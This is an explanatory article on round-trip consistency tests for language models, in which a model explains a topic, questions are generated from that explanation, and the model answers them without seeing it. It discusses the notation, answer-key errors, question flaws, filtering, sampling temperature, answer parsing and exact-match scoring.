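# Round-trip consistency tests for language models: explaining, questioning and answering in a loop

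## What a round-trip consistency test measures

A round-trip consistency test evaluates a language model by comparing some of its outputs with others. An experimenter asks the model to explain a topic, has a model write questions and correct answers from that explanation, and then asks the first model the questions without showing it the explanation. The score is the share of its answers that agree with the ones written from the explanation. People are interested in these tests mostly because computing the score requires no reference book or human expert.

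### One topic, three stages

In the first stage of an invented example, the model receives a request for a thorough explanation of the tides and writes a page. The page includes the claims that the largest tides, spring tides, come at new moon and full moon; that the smallest, neap tides, come at the quarter moons; and that spring tides are named after the season. The last claim is false. The name comes from an old sense of the verb "to spring", meaning to leap or well up, and spring tides happen all year round.

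In the second stage, a model reads the page and writes multiple-choice questions from it, recording the correct option for each. One question asks when neap tides occur, and the recorded answer is "at the quarter moons". Another asks where the name "spring tide" comes from, and the recorded answer is "from the season", because that is the explanation on the page.

The third stage starts in a fresh session, where the model gets only the questions and their options. Suppose it picks "at the quarter moons" and "from the season". Both picks match the record, so the score is two out of two, although one of the answers is false.

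The explainer is the model that writes the explanation, the question writer is the model that turns it into questions, and the answerer is the model that answers them. One model can play all three roles, or several can share them. The answer key is whatever the question writer recorded as correct, and it can be wrong, as it is about the season. Ground truth is the correct answer as someone outside the loop would establish it, in this case with a good etymological dictionary. A miss is a question where the answer differs from the key. A shared error is a false answer that matches a false key, which the test counts as a success.

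Closed-book answering means answering without the explanation in view. The term comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020), which trained a model to answer trivia questions from the question alone and compared it to a student who has to memorise everything before the exam. An open-book system, in that paper's usage, can search an external collection of text. Open-book answering in a round-trip test is narrower and easier, because the answerer is given the explanation itself. *NanoKnow* (2026) gave small models either a relevant passage from their training data, which it likens to a textbook, or the passage that originally came with the question, which it likens to the answer booklet. The explanation in a round-trip test corresponds to the answer booklet, since the question writer worked from it.

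### Explain-Query-Test and its notation

*Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari and Monteiro, January 2025) set out the loop in this form, though parts of it already existed. *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (Alberti, Andor and colleagues, 2019) used a similar check to filter machine-made training data. One model picked a short answer from a passage, a second wrote a question to fit that answer, and a third answered the question. The example was kept only if the two answers matched. All three models had access to the passage, which came from existing text. In *Can I understand what I create?* (Tan, Wei and colleagues, 2024), models answered questions they had generated themselves. In Explain-Query-Test, the model also writes the passage, then answers the questions without access to it.

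For each topic on a list, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The model receives the name of the topic and writes an explanation.
2. The model receives the explanation and writes a multiple-choice question with its answer key. The question should use only what the explanation contains, and should make sense to someone who has never seen it.
3. The model receives the question and its options, without the explanation, and selects the option or options it judges correct.
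4. The experimenter compares the selection with the key.

Asgari and Monteiro write K for the model's knowledge and E, Q and A for the explanation, the question and the answer. The functions g, h and f stand for explaining, questioning and answering:

E = g(K)  
Q = h(E)  
A = f(Q)

Chaining the three functions gives the paper's condition for a consistent model, f(h(g(K))) ≈ K. If the model explains its knowledge K, turns the explanation into questions and answers them, the result should be approximately K again.

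This conveys the idea well, but it isn't what the procedure measures, and it doesn't quite make sense if read literally. The function f returns answers. One sample question in the paper, on graph theory (the mathematics of networks), has ten options, and its key is the list A, C, D, G, I. A list of five letters can't be approximately equal to everything a model knows about graph theory. To give "≈" a meaning, one would have to turn the model's knowledge, K, into the same kind of thing as the answers, A, and the loop has no step that does so.

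Could someone repair the condition by defining K properly? Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, offer a definition that is precise enough to compute. For a given question, they pair each correct answer with each plausible wrong one, and have a scoring method based on the model rate both. The model's knowledge on that question is

(number of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score) / (number of pairs)

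so 1 means that every correct answer outranks every wrong one. The scores can come from the probabilities the model assigns to words, or from a classifier that reads its internal states.

Computing K under this definition requires knowing which answers are correct, which the round trip was supposed to make unnecessary. A single answer also reveals little about K. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question from three models, on about 1,700 questions. On 9% of the questions, scores from the model's internal states ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, yet the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. A closed-book test would record the model as not knowing the fact. Whether it "really" knows the fact is partly a matter of definition, but A and K clearly differ in these cases.

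The notation has another problem, which is that it makes K look like something that enters at the start and travels round. In fact every stage draws on a model's knowledge. A more literal version, with t for the topic and A* for the answer key, would be:

E = g(K, t)  
(Q, A*) = h(E, K)  
A = f(Q, K)

If different models play the roles, each line has its own K. The answerer answers from whatever it has stored rather than recovering the explanation from the question. The question only determines which part of that store is relevant. Translating a sentence into French and back, by contrast, carries the sentence itself through both steps, and anyone can compare the returned version with the original.

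What the experimenter observes is whether A equals A*, one question at a time. For N questions:

full-loop accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Aᵢ = A*ᵢ]

The term 1[Aᵢ = A*ᵢ] is 1 when the answer to question i matches its key and 0 otherwise. With 40 topics, five questions per topic and 150 matches, full-loop accuracy is 150/200, or 0.75. The formula doesn't include K, E or ground truth.

### Three kinds of agreement

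Calling a model "75% consistent" because it scored 0.75 tells the reader little, since "consistent" has no settled meaning. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research from 2019 to 2025, found no commonly accepted definition of consistency, and some of the definitions in use contradict each other. In a round-trip test, the word can refer to the answer's agreement with the key, with the explanation, or with ground truth, and an answer can easily agree with one of these but not another. This can happen in two of the tides examples. In one, the question writer recorded the wrong phases of the Moon for neap tides, and in the other, it asked about something the explanation never mentions.

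| Question | Explanation | Answer key | Answer | Agrees with key? | Agrees with explanation? | Agrees with ground truth? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When do neap tides occur? | Quarter moons | Quarter moons | Quarter moons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Where does the name "spring tide" come from? | The season | The season | The season | Yes | Yes | No |
| Where does the name "spring tide" come from? | The season | The season | "To spring", to leap up | No | No | Yes |
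| When do neap tides occur? | Quarter moons | New and full moon | Quarter moons | No | Yes | Yes |
| How far apart are spring tides? | No mention | About two weeks | About two weeks | Yes | No | Yes |

Full-loop accuracy depends only on the column for the key. An answerer therefore gets a point for repeating the story about the season and loses one for giving the real origin of the name. It also loses a point for a correct answer about neap tides if the question writer made a mistake in the key, even though that answer is faithful to the explanation.

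Researchers who study hallucination (fluent statements from a model that are false or lack support) draw similar distinctions. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, separate faithfulness to a source from factuality, and point out that a statement can have either property without the other. They class a statement as supported, contradicted or undetermined by a given piece of evidence. The two-week interval between spring tides is undetermined, because the explanation doesn't address it. A "No" in the explanation column can therefore mean either that the explanation contradicts a statement or that it leaves the statement undetermined.

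Researchers have studied the gap between key and ground truth because many benchmarks label a model's answers by comparing them with short reference answers. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define two ways to do this. Under reference faithfulness, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference doesn't support. Under factual correctness, it fails only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific claim that is untrue. Suppose the reference is "at the quarter moons" and the answer is "at the quarter moons, about a week after the spring tides". The addition is true but isn't in the reference, so the answer fails the faithfulness test and passes the factual one. The researchers collected human labels for 900 answers and compared them with the verdicts of several model judges. For most pairings of a judge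 with an answering model, the judge agreed better with the human labels when its prompt asked about factual correctness.

Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, since the answer is a letter and has no room for additions. A more important difference is where the reference answer comes from. Even the factual criterion of Valjakka and colleagues counts an answer as wrong if it contradicts the reference, which is reasonable when the references come from an established dataset. But in a round-trip test, a model wrote the reference from an explanation that a model also wrote, so we can't assume the reference is right.

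### Why anyone wants such a test

Given all this, why not just use ground truth? Mostly because it is expensive, and sometimes because nobody has it.

The usual alternative is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, list the familiar weaknesses: the best models get nearly full marks, so the scores no longer separate them; the answers are online and get into training data; and the set measures only what its designers thought to ask. They propose asking a model for everything it knows about a subject and checking the resulting statements. Checking still requires reference material, so for their main set of 10,000 subjects they gathered 152,808 documents and had another model judge whether the documents supported each statement. In a small comparison, that judge agreed with people about 80% of the time.

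Asgari and Monteiro argue that a round-trip test can rank models with no outside data except a list of topics, and present this as its main practical advantage. An experimenter interested in maritime law or beekeeping can list fifty topics in an afternoon, and every run can produce new questions, so there is no fixed set of answers to leak. The designer still influences the questions by choosing the topics. Within each topic, the questions depend on what the explainer mentions, so a subject it leaves out will rarely come up.

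The test also needs no judge stronger than the model under test. Other methods that avoid human labels often still use a judge. *CoEval* (2026), for instance, rotates a pool of models through the roles of teacher, student and judge, and gives more weight to judges that agree with the rest of the panel. With multiple-choice questions, a round-trip test can compare answer letters in a few lines of code. The tests in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) also need no stronger judge, because a model produces something with a specified property and then judges whether its own output has it.

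The case for such tests is strongest when no one knows the correct answers. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) consider models that outperform every available human grader, as chess engines already do. They find inputs whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even if those answers are unknown, and check whether the model's outputs are related in the same way. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check can't show which.

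In a round-trip test, the key and the answer respond to the same question. If that question has exactly one correct option, a mismatch proves that at least one of them is false, even if nobody knows which option is correct. A match doesn't prove that either is true, because both can be false. If the question is ambiguous or has two defensible options, even a mismatch proves nothing, so the test depends heavily on how the questions are written.

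## Obtaining the explanation and writing the questions

Asgari and Monteiro published the prompts they used for the first two stages of the loop. Two sentences are enough to get a model to explain something, but it needs a list of rules to write a question that someone can fairly answer without having seen the explanation. Models don't reliably follow those rules.

### Choosing topics and prompting for the explanation

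Asgari and Monteiro took their topics from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 14 categories such as law, physics and psychology. They extracted 20 concepts from each category, 280 in all. Using a benchmark let them compare a model's score in the loop with its score on the benchmark's own questions. Someone who doesn't need that comparison can choose topics more freely, and mainly has to decide how broad they should be. Narrow topics probably make the test harder. An explanation of "graph theory" in a page or two can do little more than define the basic terms, so the questions will be about basic terms too, whereas "the Königsberg bridge problem" would push the model into detail.

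The explanation prompt specifies a comprehensive and detailed account of the concept, including its background, key principles, applications and examples. Without that list, a model could reply with a two-sentence definition, enough for one question at most. The list also makes the questions more varied, since they can draw on names and dates from the background and definitions from the principles.

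A model required to be thorough may include claims it is less sure of, for example to fill a section on applications. This is partly useful for the test, because the model is most likely to contradict itself on those claims in a fresh session. A prompt that let it keep to what it knows best would inflate its score. However, the prompt sets no length. If one model writes 300 words and another writes 1,500, their questions will be based on very different sets of claims, so anyone comparing models should fix the length or at least record it.

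### What the question prompt requires

The question prompt ends with the full text of the explanation. Before that come slots for the concept, the type of question and the number of options, and then six requirements:

1. The question has a fixed number of lettered options. This lets a program read the reply, and it prevents the odds of a lucky guess from varying between questions.
2. One or several options are correct. The answerer can't stop at the first option that looks right or work by elimination towards a single letter.
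3. The question and every option rest only on the explanation. Otherwise the question writer could ask about something the explainer never mentioned.
4. The question doesn't refer to the explanation or to any outside context, because the answerer won't have it.
5. The question avoids phrases like "according to the text", which are the most common way of breaking the fourth rule.
6. The question and options are clear and complete on their own. This is a guard against vague wording.

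The third rule is hard to apply to multiple-choice questions. A false option can't come straight from a correct explanation, so a question writer that follows the rule strictly has to negate or distort something in the explanation. Wrong options written this way tend to be easy to spot.

The question writer ends its reply with a line listing the correct letters, which becomes the answer key. It doesn't have to justify the answers or cite the sentences that support them, so an experimenter who doubts an answer has to search the explanation by hand.

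Asgari and Monteiro used five questions per topic and had the model reword each one three times, giving 20 versions per topic. Each call to the prompt produces one question, and the prompt doesn't include the questions already written, so the model can ask the same thing twice. Law, So and colleagues (2025), in *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*, found duplicates among 14% of the questions ChatGPT-4o wrote for an emergency medicine exam and 7% of those written by humans. Adding the earlier questions to the prompt would be an easy fix.

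The second rule is also a choice about format. When several options can be correct, each one is a separate true-or-false judgment, so having two true options is not a problem. But if scoring requires an exact match, one debatable option can make the whole question unreliable. Questions with one correct answer are easier to score but harder to write well, because every other option has to be clearly worse.

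### The graph theory item

Asgari and Monteiro print only one complete example, the ten-option question on graph theory. GPT-4o wrote the explanation and the question, then answered the question. The table compares paraphrases of the options with the explanation as printed.

| Option | In the key? | Printed explanation | What settles it without the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Studies vertices and edges to model relationships | Yes | Supports it | Textbook definition |
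| B. Deals exclusively with weighted graphs | No | Contradicts it | "Exclusively" |
| C. Began with Euler and the Königsberg bridges | Yes | Supports it | Well-known history |
| D. Includes complete graphs, where every pair of vertices has an edge | Yes | No mention | Textbook definition |
| E. Edges in directed graphs are two-way | No | Contradicts it | The word "directed" |
| F. Mainly for biology, with little use in computer science | No | Contradicts it | Common knowledge |
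| G. Cycles and paths are fundamental to connectedness | Yes | Supports the part about paths | Basic knowledge of the field |
| H. Doesn't consider algorithms | No | No mention | Sweeping denial |
| I. Multigraphs can have multiple edges | Yes | Supports it | The prefix "multi-" |
| J. Developed in the late 20th century | No | Contradicts it | Conflict with option C |

A first-year computer science student could judge all ten options from general knowledge, without reading the explanation, and someone who had never heard of graph theory could get most of them right from the wording alone. Four of the five false options are the distortions one would expect from the third rule. For example, edges in directed graphs are one-way in the explanation and two-way in the false option.

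The explanation doesn't support the whole answer key either. It lists simple graphs, multigraphs, weighted graphs and bipartite graphs, but not complete graphs, so it doesn't support option D. Option G is borderline. The explanation defines a connected graph as one with a path between any two vertices, which covers paths, but it defines cycles separately and never relates them to connectedness. The two are related, since removing one edge from a cycle never disconnects a graph, but whether that makes cycles "fundamental" is a matter of opinion.

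The question writer may have ignored the third rule and drawn on its own knowledge, or the paper may print only part of the explanation. The prompt asked for applications and examples, but the printed text has no section on either, so complete graphs and algorithms may have come up in sections the paper left out.

GPT-4o selected A, C, D, G and I, a perfect match. This is weak evidence that it can reproduce its own explanation, because almost any competent model would have chosen the same letters whatever it had written. We can't tell from one question how typical it is of the others, but it presumably wasn't picked as a bad example.

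The question is also oddly worded. It tells the reader to explain the key characteristics of graph theory, which is an essay prompt, and the options don't answer it. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) reviews attempts to check questions automatically against a list of 19 flaws that educators use. The graph theory item has at least three of these flaws: an unfocused question, absolute terms, and options whose relations to each other give away answers.

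### How questions go wrong, and how often

A key can be false for two reasons. The explanation may be wrong, as it was about the name "spring tide", or the question writer may garble a correct explanation, for instance by recording that most coasts get one high tide a day when the explanation gives two. The second error seems rare with a good model. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions in *OKBench* (2025) from source articles, and every key that human reviewers sampled matched its article. But an article written by people is a better source than an explanation from the model under test.

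Questions that models write from memory give some idea of how often their own beliefs produce a false key. In March 2026, Qin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for diabetic retinopathy multiple-choice question generation*, had five models write 60 questions each. Specialists found all 60 keys correct for ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, 58 for DeepSeek-V3.1, and 55 each for Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Doubao. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging large language models to generate multiple-choice questions for epilepsy education*, report a much wider range for seven newer models, from 62% to 98%. However, their figures for agreement between raters match those of Qin and colleagues to the third decimal on five of the six rating scales, including the confidence intervals, even though the questions and raters were different. The epilepsy results are weak evidence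 until someone explains this match.

A question with two defensible answers is a problem when the answerer may choose only one, as with "When do spring tides occur?" if "at new moon" and "at full moon" are separate options. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, found a real case in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU benchmark with extra wrong options written by language models. In one question, about the change in an element's atomic number after it emits certain particles, the correct answer is "zero", but a model had added "does not change" as a wrong option. Across the benchmark, Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of questions with a supposedly wrong option that is actually correct rose from 10% to 22%, and the share with implausible wrong options from 7% to 17%. These estimates came from model judges, which agreed only moderately with human annotators.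 The best single judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Still, an increase makes sense, because any added option may turn out to be correct.

The fourth and fifth rules of the prompt are meant to prevent questions that depend on unseen text. For example, "Which of the two causes is stronger?" makes sense only to someone who has the page on tides. Instructions alone don't prevent such questions. When *MatQnA* (2025), a set of questions on materials science, was being built, models kept writing phrases like "this figure" and "based on the given content", so the researchers wrote pattern-matching code to find and repair them. A question can also depend on an unstated date. One OKBench question on British defence spending opens with "As of February 26, 2025", which keeps it answerable after the policy changes. Human reviewers judged 92% of 200 OKBench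 questions clear and unambiguous.

A giveaway option lets the answerer succeed without the knowledge being tested. The correct option may be twice as long as the others, or the only one that fits the grammar of the question. A common check is to show a model the options without the question, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the question is faulty. Balepur and colleagues give the example of the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut, or because it infers that the question is about recycling, which takes knowledge. They therefore also have the model guess the missing question, and count a correct answer as a shortcut only if the guessed question is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about popular misconceptions, this reduced the apparent rate of shortcuts from 83% to 6%. The graph theory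 item would probably pass their check, since its options make the question obvious.

The remaining problem is trivial questions, such as "Does the Moon affect the tides?", which every model gets right. Law and colleagues found that 14% of the ChatGPT-4o questions were at the wrong level of difficulty for the exam, compared with 1% of the human ones, and that more of the ChatGPT-4o questions tested simple recall and understanding. The two sets had similar rates of other faults. 6% of the model's questions and 4% of the human ones had factual errors, and 37% and 35% had flaws in the writing. Many of these faults are therefore common in multiple-choice questions, whoever writes them.

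Rejection rates for generated questions vary a lot with the standard applied. For *CARTE* (2026), a benchmark about the regions of France, two volunteers checked 1,092 questions, rejected 7.2% and were unsure about 3.9%. In *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025), teachers discarded about two thirds of the questions a model wrote for their data science courses. In one discarded question, none of the options was correct, and another tested a concept the model had made up.

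False keys and ambiguous questions lower the round-trip score by turning good answers into misses, while giveaways and trivial questions raise it, so a score can look reasonable because the errors happen to cancel. These faults also matter more as models improve. If a model scores 0.90 and 5% of the questions have false keys, up to half of its misses may be due to those keys.

Moore and Diana's review suggests that models can't be relied on to check the questions. One toolkit was right 94.1% of the time about whether a question had a particular flaw, but flaws are so rare that always answering "no flaw" would have been right 93.1% of the time. In another study they cover, by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4 found 12 of the 44 flaws that experts had identified in dental questions. Models also seem unreliable at repairing questions. When Balepur and colleagues gave three recent models flawed TruthfulQA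 questions along with a list of the flaws, between 56% and 68% of the rewritten questions had a new flaw.

### Choosing the fact first

A different approach is to choose a statement from the explanation before writing any question, which would make an option like the one about complete graphs harder to produce. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for a slightly different task. After a model answers a multiple-choice question and explains its choice, the system writes yes-or-no follow-up questions that might reveal contradictions in what the model says.

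The system first breaks the original question and the explanation into triples of subject, predicate and object. "Neap tides occur at the quarter moons" would become ⟨neap tides, occur at, quarter moons⟩. In the paper's main example, one guest at a charity dinner was donating items for auction, another was handing out flyers, and the question is who was giving. The model explained that the donor was giving items and the other guest was giving information, then chose the guest with the flyers. The system looks for four patterns, in this order of preference:

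- Path: the object of a triple from the question is the subject of a triple from the explanation. ⟨Donor, was, donating items⟩ and ⟨donating items, is, giving items⟩ lead to a question about whether donating items implies giving items. The expected answer is yes.
- Branch: a triple from the question and a triple from the explanation share a subject. The follow-up is whether the guest handing out flyers is the same as the guest giving information. Again the expected answer is yes.
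- Explanation statement: a single triple from the explanation becomes a question, "Is donating items giving?" The expected answer is no.
- Question statement: a single triple from the original question becomes a question about whether a guest handing out flyers is giving. The expected answer is yes.

The expected answers for the path and the explanation statement contradict each other. One follows the model's explanation, in which donating is giving, and the other follows its final choice, which implies that donating isn't giving. The model had already contradicted itself before the first follow-up, and Villa and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect this. A long explanation of the tides could also contradict itself, and the answer key would then depend on which sentence the question writer happened to use.

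Eight annotators rated the follow-up questions from 0 to 4, with three annotators rating each question. A question got one point if it was coherent English, a second if it was a yes-or-no question, a third if it could expose a contradiction, and a fourth if its expected answer was correct. It could get each point only if it had got the ones before. An attempt that produced no question or no expected answer counted as a failure.

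The best version used the model Llama-3 both to extract triples and to write two questions per explanation. It got top marks for 45.0% of its questions, with 30.0% failures. The best purely model-written version, in which Llama-3 wrote three questions directly from a prompt, got top marks for 38.3%, with 6.7% failures. With 20 explanations, that works out as follows:

| Version | Attempts | Top marks | Lower marks | Failures | Top marks among questions produced |
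| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With triples | 40 | 18 | 10 | 12 | 64% |
| Model only | 60 | 23 | 33 | 4 | 41% |

The triples therefore mainly reduce the number of bad questions rather than increase the number of good ones. This helps because a program can detect and discard failures, while identifying a bad question usually requires a person.

The evidence is limited, though. All 20 explanations came from one older model, Flan-UL2, answering questions from one dataset on social bias, and none was longer than four sentences. The models that wrote the questions were from 2024 or earlier. Each version in the table is also the best of several that the researchers tried, so a gap of seven points in top marks could easily be luck.

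When the systems with triples had to write three questions per explanation instead of one, their average failure rate rose from 27.5% to 52.2%, and the share with top marks fell from 37.5% to 21.7%. Short explanations contain only so much to ask about, so it makes sense to set the number of questions by the length of the explanation.

With current models, the triples may be unnecessary. An experimenter could have the question writer copy the sentence that supports each correct option, then have a program check that the sentence appears in the explanation. This wouldn't prove that the sentence supports the option, but it would make it much easier to find answers marked correct with no basis in the explanation.

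### Filtering questions by answering them again

The round-trip filter that Alberti and colleagues applied to their training data in 2019 can also catch bad questions. In their example, the passage is about Boston playing the Pittsburgh Pirates in the first modern World Series. The first model picks out the answer "1903", and the second writes a question to fit it, asking when the Red Sox first went to the World Series. The third model, which sees the passage and the question but not the answer, also picks out "1903", so the program keeps the question.

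In a manual check, 39% of 46 examples that the filter kept were correct, compared with 16% of 44 that it discarded. The filter helped, but most of what it kept was wrong, and it discarded some good questions. Puri, Spring and colleagues (2020), in *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data*, reduced that loss by writing two questions for each answer and filtering them separately, so they could keep an answer even if one of its questions was badly worded.

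Samuel, Aynaou and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, came closer to the loop by having GPT-4 write the passage too. GPT-4 then wrote a question and answer and, with the passage in view, answered the question again. Keeping only the questions whose two answers matched had mixed results. With one example in the prompt, this filtering raised the accuracy of a model trained on COVID-19 questions from 30.8% to 31.9%. With two examples, accuracy fell slightly, and on questions about policy documents it fell with either one or two. The researchers suggest that the unfiltered questions were more varied.

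Losing good questions matters little when the questions are for training data, because a model can always write more. In a test, it matters a great deal which good questions the filter removes, and that depends on whether the filter is open-book or closed-book. Suppose a question writer produces 100 questions, 12 of them faulty. An open-book answerer, which sees the explanation, matches the answer key on all 88 sound questions and none of the faulty ones. A closed-book answerer, which doesn't see it, matches the key on 70 of the sound questions and, by luck, on 4 of the faulty ones.

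| Filter | Questions kept | Closed-book matches | Full-loop accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 74 | 74% |
| Open-book | 88 | 70 | 80% |
| Closed-book | 74 | 74 | 100% |

The open-book filter removes the 12 faulty questions and keeps the 18 sound ones on which the model failed to reproduce its own explanation, which are the failures the test is meant to count. The closed-book filter removes those 18 questions and 8 of the faulty ones, but keeps the 4 faulty questions that the model happened to answer correctly. If the model gives the same answers the second time, its score will be perfect because the filter kept only questions it had already answered correctly.

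Using other models for the closed-book filter reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, since a fact that one model can't recall is often hard for the others too. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) describes a benchmark with ten questions for each fact. The researchers flagged a fact for review if four strong models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, all failed at least one of its questions. On inspection, only 43 of the 237 flagged facts had low-quality questions. Automatically deleting every flagged fact would have removed 194 good ones, which were also some of the hardest. A closed-book filter can also miss bad questions. Gérard and colleagues, whose work Moore and Diana review, flagged pharmacology questions when two models agreed on an answer that differed from the answer key, which caught only 35% of the defective questions.

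Real open-book filters are less accurate than the one in the table. A model can misread a passage, so some sound questions will be lost, especially those that require combining several sentences. Some faulty questions also pass. The question about the name "spring tide" passes because its false key agrees with the explanation, and the error can be found only by comparing the key with ground truth. Trivial questions and giveaways pass easily. "Which of the two causes is stronger?" also passes, because the filter supplies the text that the answerer won't have. Catching it requires either a search for telltale phrases or a reader who sees the question alone and judges whether it makes sense, without needing to know the answer.

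## Asking the questions and scoring the answers

In the third stage, the experimenter only has to send questions to a model and compare letters. But choices that have little to do with the model's knowledge, such as whether four correct letters out of five earn any credit, can change the score by tens of points.

### Running the answering stage

Asgari and Monteiro used a short answering prompt that contains the question, the lettered options and an instruction to select all correct options and reply with "Answer:" followed by the letters. The prompt doesn't give the number of correct options, and it neither requests nor forbids reasoning.

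Each question needs its own session. If five questions about the tides share a session, the wording of one may reveal the answer to another, for example that neap tides come at the quarter moons. Asking four wordings of the same question in one session is worse, because the model can see its earlier answer and repeat it. Chat products that remember earlier conversations are unsuitable for the same reason.

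The options should also be in a new order. One model often writes both the key and the answer, so if it favours certain letters, the two will agree more often. The published prompts may encourage this. The question prompt gives "A, C, F" as an example of a key, the answering prompt gives "A, C, D" as an example of an answer, and GPT-4o's key for the graph theory question was A, C, D, G, I. The overlap may be a coincidence, but a model that favoured the example letters would score well on that question.

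Shuffling the options after the question writer has recorded the key removes the advantage. *Does Local Video Understanding Transfer Across Encounters?* (Tan, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about outdoor video, derives the order from each question's identifier, so every model sees the same order and a rerun reproduces it. A program then translates the chosen letters back before scoring. If "at the quarter moons" was option A in the key but was shown to the answerer as option C, an answer of C counts as A. Options like "both A and B" can't be used, because shuffling changes their meaning.

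Models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, a model always takes the most probable next word. Tan and colleagues used zero, which is common, but Miller (*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to get less noisy scores. At zero, a model would always be right on a true-or-false question it normally gets right 60% of the time, and always wrong on one it normally gets right 40% of the time. In one of Miller's examples, setting the temperature to zero raises the expected score from 67% to 75%.

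The alternative is to ask each question several times at the normal temperature and average the results. In another of Miller's examples, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, asking twice cuts the variance of the overall score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions happen to be in the test.

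Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical outputs. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the software that computes attention, a core operation in these models, and the generated text changed on 39% to 55% of prompts. Many of those changes presumably didn't affect the final answer, but an experimenter who wants to repeat a run exactly should record the software as well as the model.

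Letting the answerer reason before answering can affect its accuracy even on questions of fact that require no working out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and found that reasoning helped them recall simple facts. Some of the benefit came from the extra computation. Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy on one set of questions was 20.6% without reasoning and 26.2% when its reasoning was replaced with "Let me think." repeated over and over. On another set, the same change raised accuracy from 45.7% to 55.4%. More of the benefit came from related facts that the model wrote down before answering. When some of those facts were false, the final answer was more likely to be false too.

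An answerer that reasons first partly rebuilds the explanation before it answers. This is still closed-book answering, since the model can use only its own memory, but it's easier than answering immediately. Both versions are reasonable tests, as long as every model gets the same one. Asgari and Monteiro compared o1-preview, which reasons before every answer, with four models that don't do so by default, so their comparison mixes the two versions.

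Reasoning also uses up the space allowed for a reply. Verma ran the small model Qwen3-8B on school mathematics problems with reasoning switched on and a limit of 256 tokens (pieces of words). Every reply reached the limit before the model answered, and measured accuracy was 8.4%. In a separate run without reasoning, raising the limit from 8 to 1,024 tokens raised accuracy from 0.08% to 93.18%. Experimenters can easily detect cut-off replies by counting how many end at the limit.

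### Reading the letters

A program has to extract the selected letters from the reply, and this step is a large source of error. Verma scored one fixed set of Qwen3-8B outputs with three different extraction rules, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

Multiple-choice answers are easier to extract than numbers in a worked solution, but a program can still misread them. *MDK12-Bench* (2025) points out that plain text matching marks "AC" wrong when the key is "A,C". The program should convert both to sets of letters before comparing them. Questions with ten options cause another problem, because the letters run from A to J and "I" is also an English word. *ABCD* (2026) describes how the official scoring code for MMLU-Pro looks for the phrase "answer is" followed by a letter and, if other patterns fail, takes the last letter from A to J that stands alone. Given the reply "A, C and D, though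 I can't be certain", this fallback would return I. Even without the word "I" in the reply, it would be wrong for a question with several correct options, since it can return only one letter.

How often pattern matching fails varies widely between models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that it failed on 1.3% of MMLU-Pro replies from the largest Gemma-3 model and 47.4% of those from a small Llama-3 model. Mancoridis and Hitzig audited the replies in their own tests of ten leading models and found that malformed ones were rare. But longer answer formats still cause problems. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a set of linguistics problems with many answers each, better parsing raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1.

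Tan and colleagues accept only a correctly formatted answer after the reasoning, and count truncated, missing and unreadable answers as wrong. This prevents a model from raising its score by failing to answer the hard questions. But the score then depends on formatting as well as knowledge, so it makes sense to report the share of unreadable replies alongside it. If that share is more than a percent or two, someone should read the replies.

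### Exact match and partial credit

Asgari and Monteiro don't say whether an answer with four of the five right letters counts as correct. Their measure of stability treats each selection as a single unit, which suggests they required an exact match, but anyone reproducing their results should check the rule in their released code.

Under exact match, an answer counts only if it contains every letter in the key and no others. With ten options and at least one correct, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible answers, so a blind guess succeeds about 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% if exactly one option is correct. But few answerers guess blindly. If the wording reveals whether each of seven options is correct, as it might in the graph theory question, only eight combinations remain for the other three, and a guess succeeds one time in eight.

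Exact match also heavily penalizes answerers that are right about nearly everything. If an answerer judges each of ten options correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of getting all ten right is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%.

| Accuracy on single options | Exact match with 4 options | Exact match with 10 options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 66% | 35% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% |
| 97% | 89% | 74% |
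| 99% | 96% | 90% |

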